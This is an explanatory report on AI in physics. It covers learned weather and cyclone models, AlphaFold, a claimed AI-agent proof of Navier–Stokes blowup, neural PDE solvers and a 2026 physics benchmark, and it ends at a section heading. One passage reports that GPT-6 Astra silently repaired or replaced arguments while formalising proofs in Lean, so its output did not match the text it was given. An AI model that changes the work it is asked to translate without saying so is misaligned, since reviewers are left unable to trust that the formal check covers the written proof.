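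A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network that maps one state of the atmosphere to the next. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the current state and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own output as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. A state in this type of model usually consists of six quantities at each of 13 heights, plus a few more at the surface, for every point on a grid with about 28 km spacing. With six surface quantities, that makes 84 numbers at each of a million points.

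Learned weather models train mostly on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather over recent decades, which combines a physics-based model with observations. Their forecasts normally start from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, which also relies on a physics-based model. Learned models have therefore replaced physics-based ones only in calculating how the weather develops from that starting point.

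GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise the squared error, which rewards it for predicting the average of the possible futures. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak smear over both routes. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids this by starting from random noise and refining it into one plausible next state. Repeating the process with different noise gives an ensemble. Forecasters commonly score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score,

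CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − **1**(*x* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature, say, will be at most *z*, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value *x*. Lower is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest score by giving the true probabilities.

Learned models are far cheaper to run. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, put them at 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based models, once trained. The clearest figures on skill come from Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, who describe Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. Its developers trained it on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, the average error in a storm's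 predicted position five days ahead was:

| Forecast | Error at five days |
|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km |
| GenCast | 335 km |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 370 km |

ECMWF's ensemble reaches an error of 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the learned model gives roughly 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy. Alet and colleagues compare this to a decade of normal progress in forecasting. They also report that the learned model forecasts wind speed better than HAFS, a high-resolution American hurricane model.

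This is mostly the developer's assessment of its own product, although some of the co-authors work at the US National Hurricane Center. A separate test by researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA supports this assessment. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated FGN, a closely related Google DeepMind model. On about 90 per cent of 41 storms from 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's ensemble did. However, the peak winds it forecast were often too weak.

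Forecasters already use these models. ECMWF made its own learned model, AIFS, operational in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It runs both alongside its physics-based system. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center consulted WeatherNext Cyclones during the 2025 season. They usually rely on a weighted or simple average of several models. Alet and colleagues calculated that adding their model to that average would have reduced the error in storm position by 28 per cent and in wind speed by 6 per cent. At longer range, the average of conventional models still predicted wind speed better than the learned model alone.

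### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather model's average skill is a poor guide to how well it predicts the rare storms that do most of the damage. A network trained on past weather might be less reliable for storms stronger than any on record, while the equations used in physics-based models still apply to them.

Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FourCastNet, a learned model that predates GenCast. They removed from the training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant removing every cyclone of Category 3 or above. Then they used the trained model to forecast 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class. As a control, they trained other copies on data that kept the strong storms but had the same number of moments removed at random.

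The control copies forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong storms forecast pressures hardly any lower than about 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When started from a storm that was already very strong, these copies forecast that it would weaken. They forecast ordinary weather as well as the control did, so a forecaster could not have detected the problem from the usual scores.

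In another version, the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The model could still forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean to some extent, so it had learned something from storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which stayed in the training data for every version, hadn't helped, probably because they draw their energy from a different process.

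A storm in Dubai let the researchers study this transfer in a more capable model. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. To learn why, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 mm, but left Dubai's own history unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, while the winds and pressures stayed about right. GraphCast had evidently relied on heavier storms elsewhere rather than extrapolating from weaker ones near Dubai. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

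Two larger studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every local monthly record for heat, cold or wind broken on land in 2020, including more than 160,000 heat records. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast these extremes better than GraphCast and two other learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models can't extrapolate, and expected newer ensemble models to have similar trouble.

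Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four of those ensemble models on records set in 2022 and found otherwise. For heat and cold, the learned ensembles scored better than ECMWF's at almost every forecast range, regardless of how far temperatures passed the previous record. For wind, their advantage was smaller on the more extreme records.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the earlier study selected its cases. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, the best single forecast is 38. Anyone who examines only the days that reached 40 will find this forecast two degrees too low every time, even though nothing was wrong with it. GraphCast gives single forecasts of this kind, which average over possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem and also checked cases where the forecast itself exceeded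 the record, and the physics-based model was still more accurate. But Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that changing only the data set used as the truth can reverse the ranking of single forecasts. Their own result has a weakness too, since the learned models' growing lead on heat arose partly because ECMWF's ensemble predicted extreme records too often.

The newer study doesn't overturn the cyclone test, because the two concern different things. A record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, and the Dubai experiment suggests that learned models can apply what they learned in one place to another. The cyclone test removed strong storms from the training data for the whole tropics. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes nearest to repeating it. That study withheld the most severe rainstorms from a network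 that generates storms, and the network still produced storms longer and more intense than any in its training data. But generating a plausible severe storm is easier than forecasting when a particular one will intensify. Until someone repeats the full exclusion with a modern ensemble forecast, the 2025 cyclone test is the best evidence on storms with no precedent anywhere, though it used only one, older model.

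### The AlphaFold objection

A reader commenting on titotal's post about band gaps asked whether AlphaFold basically refuted its argument. The reader said protein folding also had extremely complicated equations and mediocre approximations, and a neural network with enough data beat all of those approximations. The reader asked why the same shouldn't happen with band gaps.

titotal replied that AlphaFold shows only that the achievable accuracy was higher than people had thought for protein structures, not for band gaps. titotal also pointed out that AlphaFold's accuracy is around 90 per cent, not 99.9. That is about right on one common score, the average share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. AlphaFold got 0.88 on it at CASP14, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Finally, titotal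 guessed that the rules of folding had never been "known" in the way the Schrödinger equation is, so that AlphaFold had to beat only human rules of thumb.

The last point is the weakest. The Schrödinger equation governs both a protein's atoms and a crystal's electrons, and in both cases people used approximations because they couldn't solve it. Other readers gave better reasons for treating the problems differently. One noted that a fairly crude, non-quantum model of atoms joined by springs describes much of how a protein folds, whereas a band gap is entirely quantum-mechanical. Another suggested that evolution had selected proteins that fold reliably, which would make them much easier to predict than arbitrary chains. If so, AlphaFold could succeed on nearly all the proteins biologists care about without having solved folding in general.

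The objection defeats one version of titotal's case. Before 2020, someone could have used the same kind of evidence to argue that no program would soon predict protein structures to within the width of an atom. Simulations took too long, the approximations were poor, and experts were pessimistic. That argument would have been wrong because it assumed that the answer had to come from a simulation. AlphaFold predicts the final structure without simulating the folding process. AI weather models take six-hour steps, while solving the equations requires steps of minutes. Both use shortcuts that Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, and nobody could have told from the equations that these shortcuts existed.

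These successes don't imply that AI will predict band gaps as well. Even the larger collections of measured gaps hold thousands of materials, not hundreds of thousands. Crystals also have no evolutionary history. A protein has gone through millions of mutations, and biologists can infer from DNA which kinds of changes leave its shape intact.

### What made these problems tractable

Both successes relied on archives that took decades to build. Experimentalists had been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. Weather services had observed the whole globe by satellite since the 1970s, and ECMWF had turned the observations into a consistent record. The networks then took only a few years to develop. In terms of the bottleneck bound, the slow part of the work was finished before the AI part began, so these cases are a poor guide to how fast AI could make discoveries in a field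 where researchers still have to take the measurements.

Developers also had a way to score their predictions that was hard to dispute. CASP compares predictions with structures that the entrants can't have looked up, and developers can check every forecast against the observed weather within days. A team that tries hundreds of network designs needs this kind of feedback to know which are better.

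The third ingredient was regularity, meaning patterns that carry over from one case to another. Amino acids that touch each other change together in nearly every family of proteins, and air obeys the same physics over Florida as over Dubai. Without such patterns, a larger archive would only add unrelated facts. The cyclone test shows that predictions suffer when the relevant pattern is missing from the data.

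Neither system is an LLM, and people chose the task for each. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a review of AI in science, classes AlphaFold as "specialized scientific AI", separate from assistants and agents. People decided that protein structure was worth predicting, collected the data, and built what they knew about geometry and evolution into the network. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can remove a bottleneck that experts have already identified and measured, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could identify one on its own.

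Some other physics problems meet the same conditions. One is predicting the forces between atoms, where DFT calculations supply the training examples. Another is sorting particle collisions, since physicists can simulate millions of them and know the right label for each. Here too, the network can learn the simulation's errors.

Seasonal forecasting is harder because the good global record covers fewer than 50 winters. Zhang and colleagues mention a learned seasonal model that performed poorly when a pressure pattern over the North Atlantic went outside its training range. Climate projection is harder still, because a forecast for 2070 can't be scored until 2070 and warming keeps moving the atmosphere away from the conditions in the archive. High-temperature superconductors come in only a few families, and physicists disagree about why they superconduct. There is no archive of right answers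 for an unknown law of nature.

Turbulent flow lies somewhere in between. Instruments can't record an entire flow down to its smallest eddies, but simulations can produce that record for simple cases, using a great deal of processor time.

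## The Navier–Stokes equations and the simulation of turbulence

In September 2026, AI agents proved a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations that mathematicians had been seeking for decades. Engineers use the same equations to simulate the air around a car, and these simulations take as much computation as they did before the proof.

### The equations and the prize question

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, such as water, they are

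∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**,  ∇·**u** = 0,

where **u** is the velocity at each point and time, and *p* is the pressure divided by the density. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Its first term is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and its second is the change the parcel undergoes by moving to a place where the flow is different. On the right are the forces per unit of mass: the push from high pressure towards low, the friction between neighbouring layers that move at different speeds, and any outside force **f**. The viscosity, ν, sets the strength of the friction. The last equation means that the fluid can't be compressed, so as much flows out of any region as flows in.

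Most of the difficulty comes from the term (**u**·∇)**u**, which multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change in space. This term can sharpen differences in speed within a flow, while viscosity smooths them out. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether viscosity always keeps a three-dimensional flow smooth, or whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

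The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them would solve it. Versions A and B require a proof that every flow that starts smooth stays smooth when there is no outside force. Versions C and D require finding a flow that starts smooth but breaks down, and the mathematician may choose a smooth outside force to act on it. A and C are set in unlimited space, while B and D are set in a box that repeats in every direction.

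### How the proof works

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the prize problem. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force, and its speed becomes infinite at one point although its total energy stays finite.

Any flow at all satisfies the equations with a suitable force, because one can choose the flow first and define **f** as whatever is left over. The hard part is to find a flow whose leftover force stays smooth even at the moment of blowup, when the separate terms in the equation become infinite. The construction in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* has four parts:

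1. At the centre is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. If τ is the time left before blowup, its radius shrinks as τ^(1/2), its height as τ^(1/2 − *h*), and its speed grows as τ^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100.
2. Around the vortex is a ring where the flow joins a calmer exterior. The forces don't balance there, and the imbalance grows without limit.
3. Small ripples in the ring draw energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers, grow, and then die away through viscosity. While they last they carry momentum in or out, and on average this transport cancels the worst of the imbalance.
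4. The ripples cause errors of their own. Repeated rounds of correction shrink the errors until the remaining force is smooth.

Suppose *h* is 0.005. When the time left, τ, has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the radius of the vortex has fallen by a factor of 100 and its speed has risen by a factor of about 105. Its energy, which scales as τ^(1/2 − 3*h*), has fallen by a factor of about 87, because the fast region is so small.

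OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once, using an internal model it described as significantly more capable than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time they had written about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). OpenAI did not say how much the computing cost, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an outside guess of about a million dollars.

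People assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and also gave them easier problems. About 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The team then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to pass the best ideas from group to group. People therefore did a lot to manage the research, but OpenAI does not report that anyone supplied the mathematical idea.

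### Earlier work and the dispute over credit

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing blowups for several years using outside forces that weren't fully smooth. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described their strategy. They add small, fine-grained waves to a flow, the flow amplifies the waves until they dominate, and then they add still finer waves. The waves have hardly any effect on the larger flow that amplifies them.

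Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took up this programme about a year earlier, in a private collaboration that relied heavily on LLMs. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force.

OpenAI's proof also uses a smooth force, but its mechanism is different because it depends on the ripples acting back on the larger flow. Lei and Ren (2026) draw the same distinction in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, and trace parts of the method to other human work, including convex integration, a technique that uses fast oscillations to produce a desired average force. The Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa programme had made the forced versions look promising, but OpenAI's proof is not simply the next step in that programme.

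The dispute is over how OpenAI came to work on the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that Buckmaster says the company began its run after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. OpenAI confirms that it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, but says it realised only later that the rumours were about the two mathematicians. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, or accessed anyone's user data to solve the problem. However, Buckmaster had used Codex, and OpenAI concedes in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and won't claim the prize.

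No outsider can settle this dispute from the public record, but the facts both sides accept bear on the speed of discovery. A rumour that a problem can be solved helps any researcher, and OpenAI's 88 hours don't include the years people spent finding out which versions of the problem might be solvable.

### How far others have checked it

GPT-6 Astra turned the proof into Lean code in another 17 hours, and the code passed Lean's check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that this shows the theorem is true. But they argue that it doesn't show the 166-page written proof is correct, because the AI was free to repair or replace arguments while translating them.

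Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a school exercise. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, but the proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code passed. In the Navier–Stokes paper, they found a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but five in the Lean code. For another bound, the code proves a different inequality by a different argument. Neither mismatch is an error in the written proof, and they don't claim to have found one.

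People have to check the written argument separately, and some have made substantial progress. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University rewrote it for human readers in two papers, for which they claim no original contribution. They also simplified some steps. For example, their ripples cancel the whole imbalance at once, whereas OpenAI's version first cancels only its largest part. Two specialists who can rebuild and simplify a proof presumably understand it, so their papers are stronger evidence for the written version than the Lean code is. Both papers are preprints. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (November 2026) still describes experts as verifying the result.

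The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". On 4 December the institute still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled, and it has not announced a prize. As of early December 2026, the forced theorem has a formal verification and a detailed independent exposition, but there is no sign that a journal has finished reviewing it.

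Most people understand the Navier–Stokes problem as the question of whether a flow can blow up without an outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, released a claimed proof that it can. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they first computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact one lies nearby. He called the strategy broadly clear but said the paper needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof. The paper comes with Lean code, but its claim is less secure than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported within a week that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released, and that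 nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the real problem.

At first it was doubtful that the forced result was major, in the sense of changing what other researchers do. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The result is now beginning to count as major in mathematics. Lei and Ren have done much of the rewriting, and *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* credits the proof with fresh ideas.

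### What it costs to resolve turbulence

The Reynolds number indicates how turbulent a flow is likely to be. For a flow of speed *U* and size *L*,

Re = *UL*/ν.

The Reynolds number is the ratio of the time viscosity needs to smooth out a disturbance of size *L* to the time the fluid needs to cross that distance. It is below 1 for honey creeping off a spoon, about 10,000 for water leaving a one-centimetre tap opening at a metre per second, and about 8 million for air passing a four-metre car at 30 metres per second.

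At high Reynolds numbers, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the smallest are so small that viscosity turns their energy into heat. The large eddies supply energy, per unit of mass, at a rate of about *U*³/*L*. In 1941 Andrei Kolmogorov argued that this rate and the viscosity alone determine the size of the smallest eddies, η. Only one combination of the two is a length:

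η ≈ (ν³*L*/*U*³)^(1/4) = *L* × Re^(−3/4).

A simulation that resolves everything, which engineers call direct numerical simulation, needs grid points about η apart. That makes Re^(3/4) points along each direction and Re^(9/4) in three dimensions. It also has to take short time steps, since the fluid shouldn't cross more than about one grid cell per step. Following the flow for the time it takes to travel the distance *L* therefore requires about Re^(3/4) steps. The total number of operations grows as

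Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³.

If the Reynolds number goes up a hundredfold, the grid needs about 32,000 times as many points and the simulation about 32 times as many steps, so the amount of computation rises by a factor of a million. For the car, the formula gives some 3 × 10¹⁵ points. P. K. Yeung and colleagues ran one of the largest simulations of turbulence so far on the American supercomputer Frontier, using 3.5 × 10¹³ points, about a hundredth as many. These figures are rough, because the formula leaves out constant factors and the thin layers of air along the car's surface require even more points.

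Engineers can still simulate turbulent flows because they rarely need the details of every eddy. They compute the average flow, or only the large eddies, and represent the rest with an approximate formula. This formula plays a role like that of the approximate exchange–correlation term in density functional theory, and it has the same weakness. A formula that works for one kind of flow can fail for another.

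OpenAI's theorem establishes that a particular flow exists under a specially designed force. It doesn't provide a method for computing other flows with fewer grid points. A proof that flows always stay smooth wouldn't have reduced the computation needed to simulate them either, because a smooth flow can still contain eddies a ten-thousandth of its size. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) also points out that the theorem doesn't cover flow along walls, such as the flow in pipes and over wings.

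The flow in the proof isn't turbulent in the usual sense, either. The Reynolds number of its spinning core grows only as τ^(−*h*), where τ is the time left. With *h* below 1/100, a tenfold increase requires τ to shrink by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. A real liquid is made of molecules and would stop behaving as a continuous substance long before then.

Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would likely yield "a new toolkit" for complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence. That is plausible, but people or AI systems would have to turn the ideas in the proofs into better approximations, and none of the work on the proofs so far has done this.

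### Neural networks as solvers

Some researchers hope that neural networks can get round the cost directly. One kind is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis popularised in a 2019 paper. The network takes a position and a time and returns the velocity and pressure there. A training program picks many points, measures how badly the network's output violates the equations at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce

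loss = average of |∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** + ∇*p* − ν∇²**u** − **f**|² + average of |∇·**u**|² + average of |**u** − known values|².

The known values are the starting state and the conditions at the edges. A PINN can be trained without simulation data, but each training run solves only one problem, so a different starting state usually requires retraining.

Nick McGreivy tried the method as a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton, and described the experience in *Understanding AI* in 2025. He began with the one-dimensional Vlasov equation, a simple equation for the motion of charged particles. The network's answer looked nothing like the known solution, though after a lot of tuning he got something similar to it. He then tried a slightly harder equation, which includes the electric field that the particles create, and couldn't get a decent result with any amount of tuning.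 A friend at another university had run into the same trouble.

Others have found a likely cause, which is that a PINN has to fit all times at once, whereas a conventional solver steps forward from the starting state. In 2021 Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that PINNs could fail even to model a simple wave moving along a line, once the wave was fast enough. Their networks were large enough to represent the right answer, but training didn't produce it.

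Learned surrogates for fluids work more like the learned weather models. An influential example is the Fourier neural operator, which Zongyi Li, Anima Anandkumar and colleagues at Caltech introduced in 2020. They reported that for a two-dimensional flow on a 256 × 256 grid, the network took 0.005 seconds and a conventional solver took 2.2 seconds, which made the network 440 times faster.

But the network was less accurate. Its typical error ranged from about 1 per cent for the most viscous flow tested to more than 10 per cent for the least viscous. If errors of that size are acceptable, the conventional solver can also use a coarser grid. A 64 × 64 grid would have a sixteenth as many points and allow time steps about four times as long, which would make the solver some 64 times faster and reduce the network's advantage to about sevenfold. That figure is only an illustration, because whether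 a 64 × 64 grid is accurate enough depends on the flow.

McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory checked for this problem across the field in a 2024 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They required each paper to compare its method with an efficient conventional one, and to do so at equal accuracy or equal running time. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on equations related to fluids, 60 (79 per cent) failed at least one of these two requirements. When the comparison used a stronger conventional method, the claimed speed-ups usually shrank or disappeared. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers tend not to publish negative results, which would make even a careful reader of the literature too optimistic.

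The review covers papers up to 2024 and provides little evidence about what the best networks could do later. It is still a good guide to interpreting claims of large speed-ups.

### Physics foundation models

Since 2025 several groups have trained single networks on many kinds of physics, hoping to repeat the success of LLMs. Florian Wiesner, Matthias Wessling and Stephen Baek presented the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT) in September 2025. They trained it on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including shock waves, heat convection and flow around obstacles. GPhyT receives a few successive snapshots of a flow, without the equations, and predicts the next one. It made plausible predictions for some kinds of flow missing from its training data, and it beat the specialised networks its developers compared it with.

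The comparison models were other neural networks. The result supports the claim that one network can learn many kinds of flow, but it doesn't show how much computation GPhyT saves, because that would require a comparison with an efficient conventional solver at equal accuracy. GPhyT also works only in two dimensions, where turbulence behaves differently and takes far less computation to simulate. Walrus, a larger model that the research collaboration Polymathic AI released in November 2025, also handles three dimensions, but its main comparisons were again with other networks.

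An independent test from the same autumn bears more directly on turbulence. Mansi Sakarvadia, Michael Mahoney and colleagues found that neural operators trained on coarse grids failed on finer ones, contrary to what developers had said, unless the training data included several resolutions. A network would therefore need at least some simulations that resolve the small eddies, and each of those simulations takes Re³ operations. A surrogate trained on a thousand simulations starts to save computation only when someone needs more than a thousand answers. It can save a lot for a designer who wants to try 100,000 shapes, but none for a physicist who wants one flow at a Reynolds number that nobody has reached.

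PINNs have improved too. In 2025 Sifan Wang, Perdikaris and colleagues reported PINNs that reproduced fully turbulent flows in three dimensions, which McGreivy's experience gave no reason to expect. This widens the range of problems PINNs can solve, but it isn't a speed-up over conventional solvers.

The best counterexample to McGreivy's scepticism is weather forecasting, where learned models have beaten a very strong physics-based model. Networks have an advantage there because no weather service can resolve all the eddies in the atmosphere, so its simulation contains errors that a network can avoid by learning from observations. When the task is to reproduce a fully resolved simulation, that simulation is by definition the right answer, and a network can at best match it with less computation.

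### Anandkumar's case for learned physics

Anandkumar is more hopeful. In a 2024 TED talk she argued that language models can suggest ideas but can't do the hard part of science, which is finding out whether the ideas work in the physical world. She thinks networks that have learned physics could test many ideas by simulation and spare researchers much of the trial and error in the laboratory. In terms of the bottleneck bound, this would shrink the share of the work that AI can't speed up.

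Her group's work on urinary catheters is an example. Bacteria can swim up a catheter against the flow and infect the patient. The Caltech team used a neural operator to optimise the shape of small obstacles on the inside of the tube, 3D-printed the design and, as a final check, tested it with real bacteria. Their 2024 paper reported 10 to 100 times less contamination at the upstream end. Flow in a catheter is slow and smooth, however, so simulating it to train the neural operator took little computation. For a turbulent flow, the same method would need either training data that took much more computation to produce or less accurate simulations.

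The group's work related to the Euler equations is a better answer to the critics of PINNs. In 2025 Yixuan Wang, Anandkumar, Thomas Hou and colleagues used PINNs to look for a flow that keeps its shape while it collapses towards a blowup. They worked with the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe fluid that rises when warm and which closely resemble the three-dimensional Euler equations. Their loss was about 10,000 times lower than that of an earlier attempt by a team that included Buckmaster and Gómez-Serrano. An approximate solution like theirs can be the starting point of a proof. Jiajie Chen and Hou had already used one, computed by conventional means, to prove a blowup for the Euler equations next to a wall, and the unforced Navier–Stokes proof of November 2026 follows the same general plan.

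The usual weaknesses of a PINN hardly matter here. The mathematicians need only one solution, so slow training is acceptable, and they can rigorously bound the solution's error afterwards instead of trusting the network.

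## Solving fifty theory problems and reproducing published simulations

Besides solving equations, an AI agent can attempt a physicist's whole calculation, which includes choosing a method, writing the program and deciding whether to believe the result. Two tests of this ability in 2026 gave almost opposite results. In March, a team at Peking University reported that no agent had fully reproduced any of 30 published simulations. In October, another team reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics.

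### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of that related to current research and had answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The last requirement rules out many problems, because physicists want to publish their important new results. Most contributors therefore took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer helped. Others sent results from their notes that they had never bothered to publish.

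A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The organisers kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted a representative sample of hard calculations rather than a set chosen so that the models would fail.

Each agent received a problem as a single prompt, with no hints. It usually had eight hours, and it could write and run programs on a machine with two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, less than most laptops have. In one version of the test, it could also search the web. To make grading automatic, the organisers had the agents turn any formula into a number by inserting given values.

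| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost at list prices, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. Each agent took the test only once, so a difference of two or three problems means little. GLM did worse with web search than without it, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems that carried through to the later ones.

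The models' scores hardly changed without web access, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. That is useful in a research assistant, but it also means the test mostly measures how well a model can adapt known methods. The only problem that no model solved was of a different type, giving a plotted curve and asking for a differential equation that produces it.

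At first the organisers thought that Astra had also got several other problems wrong. When they reviewed these with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. This is good evidence that Astra worked the answers out, since it could hardly have copied a correct answer that the contributor didn't have. But disagreement prompted the checks, so a mistake that Astra and a contributor both made would probably have gone unnoticed. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely.

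The grading covered only final answers, which can be right even when the argument is faulty. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems based on published theory papers, the models' remaining failures included missing arguments and faulty theoretical structure as well as bad algebra.

### A black string in four dimensions

One of the 50 problems concerns a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. Physicists study such objects with holography, the idea that a system with gravity can be equivalent to a system without gravity on its boundary. Holography turns some questions about entropy into questions about geometry. The entropy in this problem measures how strongly one part of a quantum system is entangled with the rest, and it is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that separates the two.

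In this problem, the smaller of two surface areas determines the entropy. One surface runs through the black string's horizon to the other side, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a membrane that bounds the space, and its area stays constant. The entropy therefore rises until the growing area reaches the constant one, at a moment called the Page time, and then levels off. The task is to calculate the Page time when each of two branes makes an angle of π/10 with the vertical.

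The expected solution has four steps:

1. Find a 2021 paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions. Let *u* be the distance from the defect where the branes meet, in units that put the horizon at *u* = 1, and let μ be the angle around the defect. The area of the constant surface is then proportional to ∫ √(*u*² + *u*′²/*h*) / (*u* sin μ)ⁿ dμ, with *h* = 1 − *u*ⁿ. The exponent *n* is 3 in five dimensions and 2 in four.
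3. Write a program to find the surfaces with the smallest area. The equations have no solution as a formula, and they misbehave at the end points. The program therefore uses a series approximation close to those points and "shoots" across the rest: it guesses the surface's direction at one end, follows it to the other, and corrects the guess until the surface arrives where it should.
4. Compare the two areas and find the time at which they are equal.

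Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the test with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the five-dimensional paper and took about a day to adapt his own calculation. The weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have noticed. With web access, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of shortest curves, although the problem needs areas.

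Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation like this comes late in a research project. By then, someone has built a theory, chosen a question worth asking, and turned it into something they can calculate. These earlier stages take physicists like Daniel Harlow nearly all their time. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the organisers' experience, current agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The organisers acknowledge that these are unmeasured impressions.

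### Errors in the answer keys

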